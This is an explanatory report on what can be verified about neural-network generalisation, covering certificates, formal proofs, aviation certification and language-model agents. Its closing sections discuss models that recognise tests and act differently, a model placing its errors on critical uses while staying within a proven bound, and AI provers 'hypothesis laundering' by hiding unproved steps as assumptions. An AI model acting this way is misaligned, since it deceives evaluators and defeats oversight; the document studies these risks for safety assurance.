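These networks are small, but the calculations were slow. The pole task took 48,000 queries and the traffic task 24,000, of which 12 had not finished after 12 hours. Amir and colleagues therefore checked whether faster methods would do as well. Gradient search found the same largest difference as the verifier for 56 of 120 pairs in the pole task and 38 of 120 in the car task. In both tasks, failing networks then remained under all three removal rules they tried. Gradient search did better on the traffic controllers.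 In a set trained on longer interactions, it matched the verifier on 111 of 120 pairs and removed every failure.

Selecting networks by comparing their outputs on 1,000 random inputs left in some that failed in the car task and in one of the two sets of traffic controllers, but not in the other experiments. The team also tried a standard uncertainty method, which looks for groups of networks whose outputs vary little on sampled inputs. In the pole task, the group with the least variation, out of all 560 possible groups of three, included a network that failed. The verifier improved the selection, though in some experiments comparing outputs on random inputs would have been enough and would have taken much less computation.

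### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose three networks trained on [0, 1] have learned x, 1.01x and ReLU(x). On [−1, 0] their disagreement scores are 0.505, 0.51 and 1.005, so the procedure removes ReLU(x). This is the right choice if the correct answer is x everywhere. But if the answer is a quantity that cannot be negative, such as rainfall, and is 0 on [−1, 0], the procedure has removed the only correct network. The training data and the verifier's results are the same in both cases.

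Trained networks can also learn the same wrong rule, as the BERT runs did. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees neither correctness nor generalisation, and that it assumes a task has only one good solution. In the pole and car tasks, their distance measure compares two networks only on inputs where both push in the same direction, so it can miss inputs where one pushes left and the other right.

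The verified limit on how far two networks differ can certify one of them if there is independent reason to trust the other. If separate evidence shows that an established controller is within 0.1 of the correct output throughout a domain, and the verifier proves that a new network never differs from it by more than 0.05 there, then the new network is within 0.15 of the correct output. This holds for every Q on the domain.

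For some control systems, people can state the requirement directly, without a reference network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, tools must determine whether a learned safety certificate holds in every state within a bounded space of two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 claims, proving six and refuting six. Such a proof still depends on the model of how the system moves.

### Learned models of fog and blur

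For photographs, the region is hard to describe. A box large enough to contain both a clear image and its foggy version also contains many images that show something else. If every colour value can move by half its range, any photograph can become a uniform grey image. The boxes around a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog then both contain that grey image, so no classifier can answer "cat" throughout the first box and "dog" throughout the second.

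Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a second network describe the region. They train a generator G on examples of a change such as fog. It takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered image. The region around x is the set

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where μ and σ are networks that set the typical change for that image, and δ limits how far the change can depart from it. Wu and colleagues attach the generator to the classifier and verify the combined network for every z within the limit.

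The generators end in sigmoid units, which a solver cannot split exactly into two linear cases, so the method starts by enclosing the sigmoid curve in rough linear bounds. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the real network does not produce, the method adds a piecewise-linear bound that touches the curve and excludes it, then tries again. In one experiment with slanted digits, the largest provable δ averaged 0.104 with a relaxation alone, 0.139 with splitting and 0.157 with this refinement.

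The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify within 20 minutes each.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

A low certified share does not necessarily mean that the classifier fails, because the verifier may have run out of time. Training on the generator's images helped most. For slanted digits at δ = 0.1, it raised the certified share from 62.4% to 86.6%. Invariant risk minimisation, which received no information about the type of change, reached only 37.0%, although its measured accuracy on generated images was higher than that of ordinary training.

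Solvers can now handle problems of this size. VNN-COMP 2026 included 72 claims about slanted digits from this line of work, and six tools settled all of them. It is harder to establish that the generator's images match those the classifier will receive. Despite the paper's title, its fog, blur and other changes come from image-processing code, not from photographs taken in fog. Wu and colleagues list the generator's match to reality as a limitation and suggest that people inspect the generated images and counterexamples.

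*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Wu's co-authors, includes this work and training methods based on similar generators. Robey trained a generator on the differences between the training hospitals in the tissue image dataset discussed earlier. The generator can imitate those differences, but images from a new hospital may differ in some other way.

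We can write this dependence as a bound. Suppose every deployment image is an altered version of some original with the same correct answer. The classifier can be wrong only if it has no certificate for the original or if the altered image lies outside the certified region, so

R_Q(f) ≤ (share of originals without a correct certificate) + (share of altered images outside their regions).

For fog at δ = 0.2, the first term alone is at least 36% in Wu and colleagues' sample. The second term is worse than it may seem, because a generator controlled by a few numbers produces only a thin sheet of images in the space of all possible images, and a real photograph will almost never match one of them exactly. One would also have to certify a small box around every generated image and measure how often real foggy photographs fall inside these boxes.

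That measurement requires a sample of real foggy photographs with known originals. If those photographs were also labelled, testing the classifier on them directly would probably give a tighter limit for that particular fog. But the certificate also covers other mixtures of light and heavy fog, as long as the images stay inside the certified regions.

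## What does a machine-checked proof of generalisation cover?

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition gave at least one faulty answer, so it matters who or what checks a proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Its small core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or theorems already proved, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Neural network verifiers analyse one network at a time, but a proof assistant can handle general mathematics, including statements about every probability distribution and every sample size, such as Hoeffding's inequality.

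### Four layers of a verified claim

In the earlier example, a network got 200 of 10,000 test images wrong, which gave a 95% upper limit of 2.25% on its risk. Anyone who uses this number in deployment relies on four things.

| Layer | In the example | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The binomial limit is valid for independent draws | All of it |
| Code | The program counted the errors and calculated the limit correctly | All of it in principle, though people rarely verify the whole program |
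| Data record | The 10,000 images were drawn for the test and played no part in training | Which files a computation used and whether they have changed, but not how people collected them |
| Premise | Deployment images come from the same distribution as the test images | Only whether data already collected contradict it |

Cryptography helps verify the data record. If a company publishes a digital fingerprint of its network before anyone draws the test images, it can later show that those images did not influence the network. But the fingerprint cannot be used to check whether the photographer left out night scenes.

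Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, cover parts of the code and data layers with zero-knowledge proofs, which show, without revealing the data, that someone carried out a computation correctly. Here the computation is a new generalisation measure, which moves the trained weights through a series of small steps and records how sharply the training loss can rise after each. For VGG-11, an image classifier, the proof took 89 minutes, whereas proving every step of training would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours, or over 13 years. The proof ties the measure's value to a training set that the company committed to, and assumes that this set is authentic. Tan and colleagues say that nobody can certify generalisation directly. A correctly calculated measure is still only evidence about the risk under P, for the reasons that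 applied to the older sharpness measures.

### A network with a bound checked in Coq

Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved generalisation bounds in Coq for networks trained with ordinary software. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs and recognised handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset, with 240,000 training examples and 40,000 test examples. For the training data they proved a compression bound in which every network has a description of the same length, and for the test data they used Hoeffding's inequality. The table gives the upper limits on the error rate, with a permitted failure probability δ of one in a billion.

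| Weights | Total size | Test error | Limit from training data | Limit from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits each | 15,944 bits | 7.4% | 22.7% | 9.0% |
| 16 bits each | 127,104 bits | 4.3% | 47.1% | 5.9% |

The proof doesn't depend on the training software, so a bug there could produce a bad network but not a false bound. A bug in counting the errors could produce a false bound, and for this step Bagnall and Stewart used unverified code to feed images to the network and average the results. They also took two textbook inequalities and some facts about computer arithmetic as axioms.

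The theorem assumes a procedure that begins by drawing independent examples from a distribution P. Coq checks that the bound follows from this assumption, but it cannot check that the actual training examples were drawn this way. Bagnall and Stewart note that their guarantees do not rule out poisoned training data, interference with the sampling or a shift in the distribution at deployment.

### Learning theory in Lean

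Other researchers have formalised more general theorems. An early example is *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), about rules that compare a single number with a threshold. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved a bound for infinite classes of functions. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random noise. Give each of the n examples a random sign σ_k, either +1 or −1, and calculate

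the largest value of |(1/n) · Σ_k σ_k f(x_k)| over all functions f in the class.

The Rademacher complexity R is the average of this value over random signs and random samples. If all the functions lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no function's sample average differs from its true average by more than

2R + b·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n).

To bound an error rate, we let the functions be the 0/1 losses of the networks in a class. If the networks can fit any labels, as in the random-label experiments, some network has a loss of 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 everywhere else. R is then at least 1/2, and the bound on the gap is at least 100%. The Lean theorem is true for such networks, but the gap can't exceed 100% anyway, so the bound doesn't limit it.

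The formal proof makes explicit a condition that textbooks often leave implicit, which is that the largest gap over the class must have a well-defined probability. This may fail if the class contains uncountably many functions. Sonoda and colleagues therefore prove the bound for countable classes and extend it to classes where each output varies continuously with the parameters. The 0/1 loss does not meet this continuity condition, because it jumps when a small change in a weight changes the network's answer. But a network stored on a computer has only finitely many possible weight settings, so the countable version covers it.

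Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised sharper tools from the same theory in about 30,000 lines of Lean. People planned the proofs, and the AI tool Claude Code wrote most of the formal steps, in about 500 hours of supervised work. The AI proved about 15% of the results alone and another 30% from a sketch. For about 40%, people first wrote a full proof in ordinary language, and the remaining 15% needed closer human intervention. The team also found conditions missing from textbooks. For example, Dudley's entropy integral, a theorem that bounds the expected maximum of a random process, is often stated without the conditions that ensure the averages exist.

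### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Zhang, Lee and Liu report three false target statements that passed several rounds of AI review. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which would have been valid only if the curve never rose above the rectangle. The AI could not prove these statements and kept proposing larger rewrites until people found counterexamples.

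A statement can also be true but much weaker than it looks. One of the project's main results concerns linear regression with n examples, r independent directions in the input data and noise variance σ². It says that there are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), the average squared error is at most

C₁ · σ² · r/n.

This error is an average over the training inputs, so a further theorem is needed for new inputs, even if they come from P. The constants are a more serious problem. In the Lean statement printed in the paper, "there exist constants" comes after the choice of model, number of examples and estimator, so the constants may depend on all three. A large enough C₁ then makes the statement true for any single problem and any estimator, however inaccurate. The textbook theorem is useful because the same constants work for every n. The Lean proof may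 well establish this too, but the statement does not include it.

AI agents create a further risk, which Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call "hypothesis laundering" in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. An agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption or hide it in a definition. The file still compiles, with no gap marked in the proof. In a generalisation theorem, the added assumption could be that the shift is harmless. Wei and colleagues use an auditing agent to compare each assumption with a passage in the source textbook, and people also audit the proofs. No such textbook exists for a theorem about a particular hospital, so someone who knows the hospital has to check the assumptions.

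AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of hard research theorems, so proving the theorems behind a generalisation guarantee takes much less work. Code should also become easier to verify, because the claim that a program meets its specification is itself a theorem. But AI cannot prove from the mathematics alone that a test set was independent or that next year's patients will resemble this year's.

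### Proving accuracy from the weights

If the input distribution is defined exactly, one can prove a network's average accuracy without sampling. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) equally likely sequences gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks. This method needs no sampling assumption or confidence level, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

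To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks perform the task. Each network gives every number in the sequence a weight and copies the numbers in proportion to these weights. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 30. Sequences whose largest numbers are close together are harder. If the sequence contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

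Because the network averages over the sequence, a proof can skip most sequences. It only has to check those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it is right on the sequence itself. Even shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. They replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the largest possible error from doing so.

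| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Approximations without a trick for adding limits | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third needs a sixteenth as many operations as the second but loses 25 more points. When two quantities depend on the same variable, the trick in the last row is to combine the parts that depend on it before minimising. For example, if y lies between 0 and 10, minimising the two terms of y + (−y) separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, while combining them first gives the correct minimum of 0.

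These proofs cover every possible input, but they bound average accuracy over the uniform distribution. The copying step is reliable only for numbers from about 7 upwards. About one in 7,000 sequences contains only smaller numbers, so failures on these sequences would barely lower the average. If a deployment produced only such sequences, a bound of 95.3% would guarantee nothing about its accuracy. Gross and colleagues say their method extends easily to other input distributions, but someone has to specify the distribution.

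### Errors that nobody can explain

The short proofs lose so much accuracy because they must assume the worst about every part of the network that they do not explain. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in size. If nothing is known about the signs, the only safe limit is 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated each of four matrices that the network multiplies together. Each approximation was good, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate.

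A better explanation of how a network works can give a tighter bound on its accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. The paper's program builds an idealised network from a proposed explanation, then calculates a limit on how far the real network can differ from it. The resulting accuracy bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be weak. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than running every input. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also gives a formal proof of how a small network adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

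For language models, the method does not yet work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) replaces handmade explanations with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers with one list of features. If e_l is the limit on the description's error at layer l, then

e_l = K_l · e_(l−1) + the new error at layer l,

where K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If every layer adds 0.01 and K_l is 1, the limit after ten layers is 0.1. If K_l is 2, it is about 10. On small language models the bounds were useful for single layers of one type but vacuous for a whole model. The proof would in any case limit the loss on a given dataset, so a claim about new text would need a further argument.

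### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with heuristic arguments, which treat unexplained errors as independent unless there is a known reason they are not. The Alignment Research Center is developing such methods. One of its papers, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), describes a way of estimating a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. The method starts from the mean and variance of the inputs and calculates approximate means, variances and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn.

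For networks with n units per layer and random weights, they proved that at high precision this takes about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew for rarer outputs. But the error guarantee holds on average over random weights, so it does not bound the error for a particular trained network.

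Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates why rare outputs matter with a catastrophe that requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. If the events are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate this, whereas observing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three events always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that the events are independent.

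Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accept that such an estimate can be badly wrong. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, they hope that every large failure has a structural reason, which they can find by watching the network train and then build into the estimate. They do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, according to the same essay. Another difficulty, described in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that the search for explanations would have to cover a model's hidden plans even if these contribute nothing to its performance in training.

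Real inputs also have no exact definition like the one used in the random-network experiments. The Center's essay says that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so someone has to measure it. It proposes learning the input distribution from samples and using deduction only to analyse the model. The resulting estimate would apply to the distribution that produced those samples.

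### Checking the work of an untrusted party

A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans can test a supplier's network without trusting the supplier, but it cannot easily tell whether another network of the same kind would do much better. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies how a verifier with little data can check this by questioning a prover with much more data. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier that its model is close to the best in a given class, while a dishonest prover should almost never get a bad model accepted, whatever it says.

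Threshold rules show how such a check can work. Suppose the prover proposes classifying patients as ill if they score 50 or more. The verifier finds that 5% of all patients are ill and score below 50, and another 5% are healthy and score 50 or more, so the rule's error is 10%. Any higher threshold would still misclassify the ill patients who score below 50, and any lower one would still misclassify the healthy patients who score 50 or more. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 5%, so the proposed rule's error is at most twice that of the best threshold.

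Suppose there are d separate groups of patients, each with its own threshold. Learning all the thresholds takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but the verifier needs only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors and the extra examples needed for higher accuracy. The prover sends a list of how common each type of error is in each group, and the verifier tests the whole list at once instead of estimating every entry. The guarantee is again an error of at most about twice the smallest in the class. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning.

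The check applies to the distribution from which the verifier draws its labelled examples. In the standard setting, the prover's examples come from the same distribution. If the hospital uses scans of its own patients, a dishonest supplier cannot evade the check by using data from elsewhere. But an honest supplier whose data come from other hospitals may fail it, because its claims about the errors may be false for this hospital's patients. If the hospital instead uses scans from a public collection, the guarantee covers that collection and not the hospital's patients.

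## What would count as verified generalisation in an aircraft or a language-model agent?

The hospital's check covered only the distribution behind its own labelled scans. Engineers can establish whether such a distribution matches the one in use much more easily for some systems than for others. An aircraft system usually does one job under conditions that engineers can list, such as a range of altitudes and kinds of weather. A language-model agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or payment system, may receive any request that people can put into words. Aviation regulators have started to define the evidence of generalisation they would accept, and most of it relies on a list of conditions that nobody can write for a general-purpose agent.

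### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

Engineers who build conventional aircraft software write requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test until every part of the code has run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this does not work for neural networks. Engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, and one test input is enough to exercise every unit, so complete coverage is no evidence that the testing was adequate.

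The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, defines it as the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". The paper is guidance for applicants and has no legal force.

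Learning assurance depends on the operational design domain (ODD), a detailed list of the conditions under which the component containing the network must work. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the list might include ranges for distance, height, visibility and time of day. These ranges can depend on one another, since an aircraft farther from the runway should be higher. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect before training, and operators use it to monitor the inputs in flight.

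The ODD is therefore a premise that relates Q to P, but it limits only which conditions occur and not how often, so a network that fails in haze may pass a test in which haze is rare and still do badly at a hazy airport. Testing each combination of conditions separately would cover every mixture of them. Suppose an ODD has five parameters, each divided into four ranges, which makes 1,024 combinations. With 95% confidence, 300 error-free tests are enough to show that the average error is below 1%. Showing that the error is below 1% in every combination, with 95% confidence for all of them together, takes about 990 error-free tests in each, or about a million in total. With ten parameters, the total is about 1.8 billion.

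Engineers can reduce these numbers by discarding physically impossible combinations. But the test results apply to flight only if, within each combination, the images in flight resemble those in the test. If nobody thought to list wet runways that reflect the sun, the ODD gives no assurance about them.

### The objectives on generalisation

Two objectives in the Concept Paper address generalisation directly. LM-04 reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under LM-14, the applicant should verify these bounds using the test data.

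As an example of such a bound, EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension d. With n training examples, the generalisation gap is below

√((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition have about 13,000 parameters. If d is also 13,000, which is probably too low, a million training examples give a limit of about 26 percentage points. Lowering it to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

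Until better bounds exist, EASA allows applicants to derive a generalisation bound from a large test set, because such a bound does not depend on the model's complexity. This is the held-out test again, and it is a sensible choice. However, verifying the bound on the same test set used to derive it checks nothing, so the objectives of deriving and verifying the bound need separate data.

The objectives on bias and variance are weaker. EASA asks applicants to balance bias against variance when they choose a model family, although double descent has called this classical trade-off into question. It reasonably suggests estimating both by resampling the data. But for the final model, it measures bias as the mean of the training error and variance as the statistical variance of that error. A network that had memorised random labels would score zero on both, and only the separate test would reveal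 the problem.

EASA also calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. The model must be frozen at approval and must not learn in operation.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out how applicants could meet these objectives. EASA (2024) lists "generalisation guarantee" as one of the project's three main topics. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project using three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

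In the executive summary of the *MLEAP* final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues write that generalisation bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They say guarantees are hard to provide because the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality, and they recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and error analysis.

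The assumptions about data were also hard to check. The project tried many methods for assessing whether a dataset is complete and representative, and found that none measured these properties directly and all needed careful interpretation by experts. So even with a well-defined ODD, the claim that the data cover it depends partly on human judgement.

Collision avoidance is the easiest of the three applications to verify. The network has to reproduce a table of advice for a limited number of situations, so people can check its output against the correct answer at every entry. It also has few inputs, so properties can be verified over the whole domain. No such table exists for photographs of damaged aircraft. The target there was 95% accuracy, and Galibert and colleagues ask how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed. If lightning strikes caused 5% of the damage and the network missed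 exactly those cases, it would still find 95%.

### Rules and standards in 2026

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal keeps the main elements of the Concept Paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that organisations would have to define an operational domain and show that their data represent it. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, forbids learning during operation, and requires monitoring in service. It does not yet cover language models; *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, lists generative AI among later extensions.

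A draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 2026, further extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. The agency's overview for a September conference (EASA, 2026) still describes assurance as evidence that a system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

Industry is writing a separate standard for developing such systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and publication was due in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning with models that do not change in operation.

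Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process rather than the trained network. The FAA wants specific evidence about the deployed system, including its expected error and the statistical confidence in that figure. This criticism has some merit, because a careful process can still produce a network with a high error rate. The FAA has agreed on a way to approve one small network, which suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. Its developer, Collins Aerospace, chose a low-risk function for the first attempt.

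### Three billion hours

European and US guidance for large aircraft requires that catastrophic failures occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need about 340 years to complete them.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether software developers could avoid this burden. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method would let them. Running several programs written by separate teams does not solve the problem, because their failure probabilities multiply only if they fail independently, and experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Testing for independence at the required level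 would take as long as testing the complete system.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how confident a test without failures should make us. Suppose every failure rate λ is equally plausible at first. After T hours without a failure, the plausibility of λ is proportional to exp(−λT), and averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all λ gives

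T / (T + t).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 10,000 hours is 50%, and the chance of surviving another billion is about one in 100,000. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual kinds, such as experience with similar systems, also fell far short of supporting claims of reliability this high.

Regulators dealt with this by giving each function of conventional software an assurance level instead of a failure rate. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D, for those with minor effects, and higher levels require a stricter development process. This approach relies on tracing code to requirements, which is impossible for a neural network's weights.

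EASA will at first accept no neural networks at levels A and B, and the draft standard stops at level C. This limit is understandable, because it falls roughly where direct testing stops being practical. Level C failures should occur less than about once in 100,000 hours. Showing this directly takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would complete in 300 days. Level B would require about 30 million failure-free hours. EASA did not derive its limit this way, and instead cites a lack of experience and of accepted methods.

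### Giving the network less to prove

The limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to the aircraft's function as a whole, so engineers can design the rest of the system to tolerate a less reliable network. For example, a camera network might miss another aircraft in 5% of frames. If a conventional tracking program needs only one detection in ten frames, and the errors are independent, the system misses the aircraft about once in ten trillion cases. But if the errors come from sun glare that lasts all ten frames, the system misses it in up to 5% of cases. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, which studies this kind of detector, includes such tracking in its safety assessment.

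A monitor that catches the network's failures raises the same difficulty. If the network fails once in 10,000 hours, the monitor must miss no more than one failure in 100,000. To show this, a tester needs to see the monitor catch about 300,000 network failures without missing any, which would take three billion hours. Engineers can create failures artificially to save time, but then they must assume that real failures look like the artificial ones.

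A monitor that engineers can prove correct avoids this burden. Suppose a network recommends altitudes, and a small conventional program rejects any altitude below the safe minimum for the terrain or above the aircraft's ceiling. A proof about that program holds whatever the network recommends, and so for every Q. The network can still waste fuel, but the program will block any altitude outside the limits. The proof still relies on a correct map and a correct position. More importantly, engineers must be able to define a safe output using quantities that the aircraft can measure reliably. They can do this for altitude but not for a network that decides whether an image contains a runway, because a program that checked the answer would have to solve the same problem.

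### Why an agent breaks the premises

Nobody can define a general-purpose agent's ODD with a manageable list of parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and people keep finding new uses for the same words. A company can limit an agent to a narrow job, such as rescheduling deliveries, but its customers will still write to it in free text.

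An agent's actions also change its later inputs. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a 0.1% chance of making one at the next step. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the agent would make an average of 0.2 mistakes per task. But a mistake can put the agent in a situation that never occurred in training, such as a half-deleted database. If the agent then gets every remaining step wrong, the average is about 19 mistakes per task. A test of single steps taken from successful tasks would measure the same 0.1% error rate in both cases. Testers can solve this part of the problem by treating each complete task as one example, but this takes more time and still assumes that the tools, websites and other agents in the test behave like those the agent will encounter in use.

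Users also adapt to the model. If one ordinary prompt in a million makes a model produce something harmful, a test on a sample of ordinary prompts can correctly certify a very low failure rate. Once someone finds such a prompt and shares it, it may make up 1% of traffic, which would make the failure rate 10,000 times as high. The distribution Q depends on the model's weaknesses because people search for them. Shift monitors might detect the change, but only after it has started.

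Finally, a model may be able to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gets the same score as one that always behaves well. This is the two-worlds argument again, with signs of a test in place of colour. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 noted that such behaviour had become more common. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025 found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly against their instructions, though recognising a test does not by itself imply behaving differently. An aircraft's collision-avoidance network has no comparable ability, since it receives only a few numbers about the positions and speeds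 of two aircraft.

One response is to make tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda proposes studying, as an open problem, whether a model contains enough information to construct the situations in which it would misbehave. If it does, developers could train on those situations, which would bring the training distribution closer to deployment.

### Where the remaining errors fall

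Even if someone solved these problems and proved an average error rate for an agent in real use, the agent could still fail in some cases. AISI describes training proposals with theorems of this form, which state that a model will have some property, such as honesty, in a share 1 − ε of cases. One such proposal is prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. AISI asks whether there are ways to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

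The answer matters because a capable model might choose where those errors fall. Suppose ε is 0.1% and people use the agent a million times, so the theorem allows about 1,000 errors. Suppose also that 100 of the million uses are critical, meaning that an error would cause serious harm.

| How errors occur | Errors in total | Errors on critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the highest rate allowed | about 1,000 | 0.1 on average |
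| Only on critical uses | 100 | 100 |

If errors occur at random at the theorem's limit of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 critical uses is about 10%. But a model that can detect the critical uses could fail on all 100 and behave perfectly otherwise. Over a million uses, its error rate would be 0.01%, well within the limit.

As with the night scenes earlier, if critical uses make up a share s of all uses, an average error of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/s on the critical ones. If s is one in ten thousand, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% on critical uses requires an ε of one in a million, which takes about three million failure-free uses to show. The tests would also have to be indistinguishable from real use.

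Errors can concentrate in critical requests without intent, because those requests may be harder. The certificates for safety judges have the same weakness. If operators can recognise the critical uses, people can review all 100 of them, so the difficult cases are the critical uses that a model detects but its operators miss.

### Learning and abstaining in use

Continued training on deployment data, called online training, is one way to deal with a changing Q. The theory here is surprisingly strong. Suppose a learner follows one of N fixed rules at random in each case, favouring those that have done well so far. Over T cases, a suitable method makes on average at most

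√(T·ln N / 2)

more errors than the best of the N rules. This holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, so it needs no assumption that deployment resembles training. With 1,000 rules and a million cases, the limit is about 1,860 additional errors, or 0.19%.

But the learner must be told the right answer after each case, and the bound is useful only if one of the rules does well. AISI also objects that such guarantees concern the average, so "single errors could still occur", and in a high-stakes setting one may be enough to cause serious harm. It asks whether similar training could use actions the agent is considering but has not yet taken. Aviation instead bans learning in operation, because testing a frozen network does not cover later changes to it. A developer who wants both kinds of assurance would have to test each update before using it.

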